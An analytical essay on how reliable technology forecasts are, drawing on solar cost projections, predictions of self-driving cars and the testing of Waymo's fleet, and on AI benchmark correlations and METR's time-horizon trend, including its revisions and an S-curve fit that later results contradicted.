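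"Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition" compiles 2,905 projections, by nine teams of modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, so by 2020 they had dropped by 80 per cent instead of the 23 per cent implied by the average projection. The projections agreed with one another, and all of them underestimated the fall. Cautious forecasts can share a cause just as optimistic ones can, and here it was probably the limits that the modellers had imposed.

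### Tests on many technologies

Forecasters have seldom tested their methods on data they had not already used. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues reviewed the literature on trend extrapolation for *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023). Of the 327 articles they read in full, only 25 met their criteria, which included a test on unused data.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran a large hindcasting test of six rules for forecasting technology costs. They gathered 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in each record, they fitted the rules to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and measured the errors. Besides Wright's and Moore's laws, the rules included one based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, and several combinations.

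Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. They also confirmed Sahal's argument, finding that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and that the value of b for each technology was close to what its rates of growth and cost decline implied. Production rarely fell much in their data, which limits the comparison because the two rules would disagree most during a fall.

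*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two rules had the same sign and a similar size in the great majority of cases. When both rules predict the same thing, a forecaster therefore has little more evidence than one rule alone would provide.

Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

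y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. A shock is permanent, so after a bad year the forecast starts again from the new, higher cost. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has this variance:

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and its effect grows with every year. The terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record m, so beyond that horizon a misjudged trend contributes more expected error than later shocks do.

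Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond widened the bands to allow for this. For solar panels they used a drift of −0.10, shocks of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, ending in 2013. Their formula gives these prices, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Central forecast | Range with about two chances in three |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.86 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.62 |
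| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.42 |

One forecast put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. Its method therefore allows for the possibility that a trend will stop, without predicting that it will.

Farmer and Lafond tested the bands with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, although they had chosen the allowance for runs to match those same errors. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Because many of the hindcasts covered overlapping years, their errors were correlated, and Farmer and Lafond used simulations to account for this correlation.

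A more serious limitation is how they chose the technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of the period could not have known which technologies would be kept. The results show how reliable the method is for technologies that do improve, but a forecaster judging a new technology also needs to know whether it will improve.

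Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar energy production, without error bands. It had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for three decades, and at that rate solar would supply about 10 per cent of the world's energy in 2025 and 20 per cent by 2027. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar supplied just over 8 per cent of electricity in 2025. That is roughly 3 per cent of all energy, so the extrapolation was about three times too high. Solar still grew faster than in an IEA scenario with high use of renewables, which Farmer and Lafond quoted for comparison. That scenario had solar at 16 per cent of electricity in 2050, and solar had passed half of that by 2025.

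### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies and forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws, and compared both with costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the actual cost more often, even though experts may know of a coming shortage or a better design. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'.

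The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason for cautious forecasts. He told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that costs will fall 80 per cent in ten years, even though solar costs had just fallen by that much.

However, the models also underestimated progress in almost every technology. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers cautioned that they had studied correlated technologies over one particular period. The six energy technologies benefited from the same years of political support, so they provide less evidence than six independent tests would. The result is good evidence that the experts were too cautious in those years, but weaker evidence that experts are usually too cautious.

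Way and colleagues applied Wright's law with error bands to the whole energy system. They specified how quickly solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) would spread, then simulated many possible paths for their costs. In their fast scenario, the world largely stops using fossil fuels by about 2050. They estimated a roughly 80 per cent chance that this would cost less than keeping the present system, even without counting climate damage. The expected saving was about $5 trillion with future costs discounted at 5 per cent a year, and $12 trillion at 1.4 per cent.

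The 80 per cent figure depends on the fast scenario happening. Way and colleagues say that they forecast costs for a given amount of deployment, not deployment itself, and that the scenario would probably need strong policies. Slower growth would mean smaller cost reductions. Gambhir also objected that material shortages might set a floor under prices, as when polysilicon became very expensive in 2021. Way and colleagues reply that their error bands reflect earlier price rises of this kind. That answers the concern about temporary shortages, but not the concern about a permanent limit that has yet to appear in the data.

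Errors in the cost forecasts may also be linked, which would widen the range of possible costs for the whole system. Higher interest rates or a trade war, for example, would raise the cost of solar, wind and batteries at the same time. But Way and colleagues assumed that people would keep building the chosen technologies even if they turned out to be expensive. In practice people would switch to something cheaper, so the worst outcomes are probably less bad than in the simulations.

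### Telling solar from nuclear in advance

Deployment rates alone would not have distinguished solar panels and batteries from nuclear power. Way and colleagues note that solar and batteries have been spreading about as fast as nuclear did in the 1970s. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast based on nuclear production in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

Solar differs from nuclear power in three ways that seem important: unit size, building time and the number of manufacturers. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity is one large reactor, while a gigawatt of solar is 2.5 million 400-watt panels, so a panel factory has far more chances to improve. A solar farm can be finished in a year or two, and its builders can use what they learned on the next one, whereas American utilities were ordering new reactors before they knew what the previous ones would cost. Solar also has many competing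 manufacturers, so the technology could survive one company's bad design. Competition can also push prices below cost. PV Tech reports that many leading Chinese manufacturers have been losing money, so some of the recent fall in prices may not last.

Such a list is easy to compile after seeing which technology won. Way and colleagues cite evidence that modular technologies, those made of small repeated units, improve faster, but that modularity explains only a small part of the differences between technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a better test by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised, then converted the ratings into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat),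 between 83 and 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. But the researchers ran this test in 2024 with a classification that others had published in 2020, and by 2020 it was already well known that solar panels had become cheap.

The one clear difference forecasters could see at the time was that reactor costs were already rising while orders boomed, whereas solar costs had been falling since the 1950s. Even this difference would have been less clear in the mid-2000s, when solar prices rose for several years. A forecaster who gave up on solar then would have missed the decade in which its costs fell by 80 per cent.

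## Self-driving cars, 2012–2026

Forecasters of self-driving cars had no direct measure of how close a car was to driving safely with no one at the wheel, whereas solar forecasters could track the price of a watt. They relied instead on indirect indicators, such as miles of test driving and the accuracy of image-recognition software. Between about 2015 and 2018 almost all of these indicators were improving, and companies promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021. The cars did not arrive on time, even though most of the indicators kept improving.

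Driverless taxis did arrive eventually. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

### What companies promised

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people could ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
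| Nissan, August 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | Its 2020 models still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
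| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| RethinkX, analysts, May 2017 | Driverless fleets would provide 95 per cent of American passenger miles by 2030 | Far below 1 per cent in 2026 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
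| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brooks recalls that for several years most car companies said they would have fully driverless software in ordinary consumer cars well before 2020.

Brin's forecast came closest, though Waymo's first public service was about three years late and covered only some suburbs of Phoenix. Forecasts of cars for sale to anyone, or of fleets that would take over most travel, were much less accurate.

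The dates also look less independent than the number of companies suggests. BMW, Ford and Lyft all named 2021 within twelve weeks in the summer of 2016. They may have reached that date separately, but it is hard for a carmaker to tell investors 2030 when a rival has just promised 2021.

### Where the confidence came from

Image recognition had improved quickly. In the ImageNet contest, where programs identify objects in photographs, the best entry's error rate fell from about 26 per cent in 2011 to about 15 per cent in 2012 and under 4 per cent in 2015. The 2012 winner used deep learning, which trains a many-layered network on examples instead of giving it rules written by programmers. Sensors were getting cheaper too. Google's early cars carried a laser scanner that cost about $75,000, and in January 2017 Waymo said it had cut that cost by 90 per cent. The Brookings Institution counted about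 $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between 2014 and 2017.

Test driving grew just as fast. According to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019), companies drove more than 2 million autonomous miles on California roads in the 2018 reporting year, up from about 500,000 the year before. Human test drivers also had to take over less often.

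Most of these trends depended on the breakthrough in image recognition and the investment that followed it. The breakthrough persuaded carmakers and investors that computers would soon see the road well enough to drive, and their money paid for more test cars, more safety drivers, and cheaper sensors. Cruise drove 9,776 test miles in 2016, the year General Motors bought it, and 831,040 in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. That growth reflects General Motors' willingness to spend at least as much as it reflects how well the cars drove.

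One investor, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, put money into Uber, Cruise and the delivery start-up Nuro within about two years. Companies filed 48 reports for 2018, but Waymo and Cruise alone drove about four-fifths of the test miles.

Forecasters went wrong about nuclear power and clock speeds because the trends stopped. A forecaster could have extrapolated most of the self-driving trends correctly and still been wrong about the cars. Image recognition kept improving, laser scanners kept getting cheaper, and test miles in California passed 9 million in 2025. The shared cause of these trends drove progress on the parts of the problem that people could easily count, but no indicator measured how well a car would handle rare situations. Learning to handle those took much longer than learning to recognise ordinary traffic.

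### What takeover rates measured

The takeover rate seemed to be the exception because it measured driving directly. Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report every year how often their cars stopped driving themselves, an event the law calls a disengagement. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a takeover counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

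Early figures showed rapid improvement. Cruise's takeovers fell from more than 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than 3 in September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo (2019) reported going from one takeover per 5,595 miles in 2017 to one per 11,017 in 2018. Analysts used these numbers to predict when the technology would reach the market. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) calls miles per takeover an important factor in its market forecasts, and reports that the figure for the top three companies had more than doubled every year since 2015.

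One weakness of the reports was that each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A cautious test driver might intervene long before a crash was likely. Cruise's technology chief, Kyle Vogt, said that its drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also thought the reports encouraged companies to test in easier places.

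Where a company tests its cars can change the average distance between takeovers. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre and one per 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. If it drives half its miles in each, it averages one takeover per 1,900 miles. If the company shifts the mix to 90% suburban driving, the average rises to 6,900 miles with no improvement in the software. Extra suburban driving also raises total test miles, so both indicators improve without any change in the car's ability.

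Waymo reported one takeover per 29,945 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report, but one per about 8,000 miles in 2021. In Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*, the IDTechEx analyst James Jeffs attributes the fall to a change in where Waymo was testing. The company was already running a public driverless service in Arizona, so its cars are unlikely to have become almost four times worse.

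This fall of nearly three-quarters barely affected the industry's trend. IDTechEx still found a 1.5-fold improvement for the top three companies in 2021, because Waymo had dropped out of the top three. An average of each year's best performers leaves out any company whose results fall because it moved to harder streets.

The figures were also a poor way to tell companies apart. Cruise reported one takeover per 28,520 miles in 2020, almost the same rate as Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never recovered, while Waymo expanded.

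Both companies criticised the statistic in early 2020. Waymo said the measure did not provide "relevant insights" into its technology, and Vogt called it a "myth" that takeovers showed whether a car was ready for commercial use, according to Claims Journal (2020). Yet Waymo had publicised its halved rate a year earlier, and Cruise promoted its own improved figure a year later. The criticism was still sound, and the regulator eventually agreed. California approved new rules in April 2026, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that takeover reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

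### The 275-million-mile calculation

Forecasters could have learned little from even an accurate takeover rate about deaths, which are very rare per mile. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so even a car ten times as deadly would have had about an 87 per cent chance of causing none.

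In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving would be enough. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, n must be large enough that a car exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

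(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is almost exactly −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered a car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. To have an 80 per cent chance of proving it, the company would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

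Injuries are much more common, so companies can learn about them sooner. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the simple test would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and detecting a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before launch. Their calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out this assumption but agrees with the conclusion. Companies often change their software, and a clean record from an old version is weaker evidence about a new one.

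Forecasters who extrapolated takeover rates avoided this problem, but they were measuring takeovers instead of crashes. If Waymo had kept doubling its miles per takeover every year after 2018, it would have reached one takeover per 526,000 miles in 2024, which is how often human drivers have a reported crash. It would have reached 92 million miles, the human distance per death, in 2031. These dates are poor estimates of when Waymo would match human drivers on safety, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash and the trend doesn't show how many would have.

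### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Waymo, which accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on how it estimates the human rate. It matches that rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not to the time of day, and adds an allowance for injuries that people never report to the police. An independent study supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. The evidence that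 Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do is now strong.

The evidence on deaths is weaker, even though Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but Kalra and Paddock's test counts every death regardless of fault.

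The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the DMV said cars had continued to enter construction zones despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo had also recalled its software in 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and in 2025, after several drove past stopped school buses.

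Driverless cars can fail together, as three did when they made the same mistake on the same day. Waymo's cars share software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in thousands, and a problem in California can interrupt service in Phoenix and Miami. Human drivers don't all develop the same new fault at once. Waymo calculates its margins of error as if crashes were independent events. That is reasonable for describing past driving, but it doesn't account for a future software fault that affects the whole fleet.

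The latest growth figures also show why miles can mislead. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 18 per cent more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Nearly 48 per cent of the miles had no passenger. September was still a record month, at about 357,000 rides a week, and freeway service had only just returned after the first pause.

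Expansion continued through most of this period. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The Chinese company Baidu also runs a large service, Apollo Go, which it reported had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Because Chinese and American companies developed their services separately, their results together are better evidence that the technology works than Waymo's growth alone, although both groups rely on the same advances in deep learning. Tesla depends mainly on cameras, without the laser scanners that Waymo uses, so its progress is a more independent test of which sensors a driverless car needs. Its 2025 service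 in Austin began far smaller than Musk had forecast.

### Optimists and sceptics

The optimists correctly predicted that computers would learn to drive, but they expected it to happen sooner and more widely. Waymo's half a million rides a week, at the recent Californian average of 4.25 miles each, come to about 110 million passenger miles a year, or about 0.004 per cent of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive annually. Even if Waymo doubled its rides every year, it would take more than a decade to reach 10 per cent.

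Some sceptics, by contrast, underestimated how quickly the technology would improve. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. By 2010 Google's test cars were driving in ordinary traffic. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point. Waymo was offering this to everyone in San Francisco by June 2024, though only within a limited area.

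How wrong the sceptics were depends partly on what counts as driverless. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California about four times per 100 rides. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous. Still, a passenger can now take a taxi across a large city with nobody in the driver's seat, which many sceptics had expected to take decades.

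Other sceptical forecasts cannot be judged yet. In 2016 the engineer Steven Shladover wrote in *Scientific American* that a car able to drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a person could handle, would not arrive until about 2075. Waymo succeeded by avoiding that problem. It chose particular cities, mapped them in detail, started where snow was rare and with little freeway driving, and kept people available to help. Forecasters on both sides had often treated self-driving as a single invention that would either arrive or not, but companies could launch a useful service long before their cars could drive everywhere.

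## AI benchmarks and time horizons as measures of progress

AI forecasters have many more direct measurements than forecasters of self-driving cars had. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models, and dozens now cover mathematics, programming, science, computer use and other skills. When Google released its Gemini 3 model in late 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. How much each of those results adds to the others depends on why models tend to improve on all the benchmarks at once.

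### How many measurements the benchmarks provide

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same subject, and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in a different subject nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another in the same subject.

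With a correlation of 0.73, the effective-number formula gives 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.73), so the 17 benchmarks are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Choosing benchmarks for variety hardly helps. Four benchmarks, one from each of Epoch AI's four categories, have a correlation of 0.68 and are also worth about 1.3 independent ones.

This calculation only illustrates the problem, because the formula needs the correlation between forecast errors, whereas Epoch AI measured the correlation between models' ranks. The ranks also depend heavily on release dates. One of the measures covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Yule's marriages and deaths correlated for a similar reason. The ranking on a benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can more easily differ from the others. Some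 pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. A forecaster could better estimate the correlation between forecast errors by hindcasting each benchmark and comparing the errors, and the result might be well below or well above 0.73.

### One component and two explanations

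Principal component analysis is another way to estimate how many separate things a set of tests measures. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the benchmarks were unrelated, no component would account for much more than a single benchmark's share of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half. All of its large weights are positive, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on everything. Many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the pattern look somewhat neater than it is.

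The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that appear unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

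A deep world and a contingent world would look different if spending slowed. In a deep world, progress would probably slow on every task, but any remaining improvement would still spread to all of them, including tasks nobody had trained for. In a contingent world, developers would have to choose which tasks to fund. Scores would keep rising on those tasks and stall on the rest, so the benchmarks would no longer rise together. Epoch AI expects that in this world every percentage point "must be paid for", and that broad progress would last only as long as growth and investment did. The shared cause of the benchmark gains would then be spending, as it was for expert systems.

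The history of language models provides some evidence for the deep explanation. Early large models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The high correlation between subjects also fits this explanation. However, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores on a public leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Larger models did better at nearly everything, which suggests that one input can raise many abilities together. Because larger models cost more, a slowdown in spending would threaten this kind of general progress too.

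More of the recent evidence favours the contingent explanation. Developers are buying specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement spread by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Both explanations are probably partly true. General training seems to have raised every score for years, while some of the latest gains seem to come from work on particular skills.

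### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and their units mean little outside the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to solve both problems by measuring models in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

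According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they have no usable times, they estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

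chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, but it calculates both horizons from the same curve, so their agreement adds little evidence.

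Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date and calculates how long the horizons take to double. Many forecasts of when AI will automate research start from this trend.

| Tasks used | Models covered | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | × 4.6 |
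| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | × 10 |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |

METR revised its figures in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. The trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

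### How much the choice of tasks matters

The horizons of the strongest models are the least certain, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

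The shape of the fitted curve can also cause a model's time horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

These problems affect the growth rate much less than the horizons. If every task took half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be halved and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Errors that grow with task length would be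 more serious, because the horizon estimates for newer models depend on the longer tasks. For example, if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

A constant doubling time can also make unequal gains in ability look equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

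The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the tasks more than the models. The growth since then can't have the same explanation, because it took place at horizons above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's. But they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

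They also found that repeated attempts provide less evidence than their number suggests. If attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60 per cent of cases, but it did so in 83 per cent. Running a model on a task eight times is therefore often not much more informative than running it once.

### The slowing curve that did not slow

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fitted an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve starts out looking exponential, reaches a turning point where growth is fastest, and then levels off. Using 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, they placed the turning point at 6 June 2025. They said they only wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a firm forecast of their own.

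Their curve still implies a ceiling that later results can test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The leading models released around that point, in June 2025, had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so the curve should have levelled off at three to four hours.

METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, with a margin of error that included the curve's ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed within two weeks of the paper's date, at 12 hours, or a little over 7 on the private tasks alone. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,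 and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than ten times the ceiling, so even the largest measurement error ErnestScribbler considered would not reconcile the curve with this result.

METR's original trend also underestimated progress. If the best time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from about 5 hours in late 2025 to about 17 hours a year later.

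The S-curve probably failed because its makers fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, where a miss of ten minutes counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon. The last few models therefore largely determined the shape, and a short run of points at the end can look straight whether or not growth is about to slow. METR avoids fitting S-curves because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings.

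Ge and colleagues' explanation of the growth has held up better than their curve. They suggest that progress comes from a series of technologies, each following its own S-curve, whose effects multiply. The first was larger models trained on more data, and the next, from late 2024, was training in step-by-step reasoning. On this view, the exponential trend continues only while new breakthroughs arrive in time to replace the old ones. The 2026 results are compatible with this explanation, but we can't tell from them how many more breakthroughs are coming.

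### Counting the same scores twice

Models reach the ceiling of any one benchmark within a few years, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method works somewhat like chess ratings. Epoch AI gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise as models improve. It chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. This lets Epoch AI compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both. The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification.

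The index is convenient, but it adds no information to the scores it combines, which now come from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its median correlation with a set of those benchmarks was 0.90. Someone who reports that a model has improved in mathematics, in programming and on the index is therefore counting the first two results twice.

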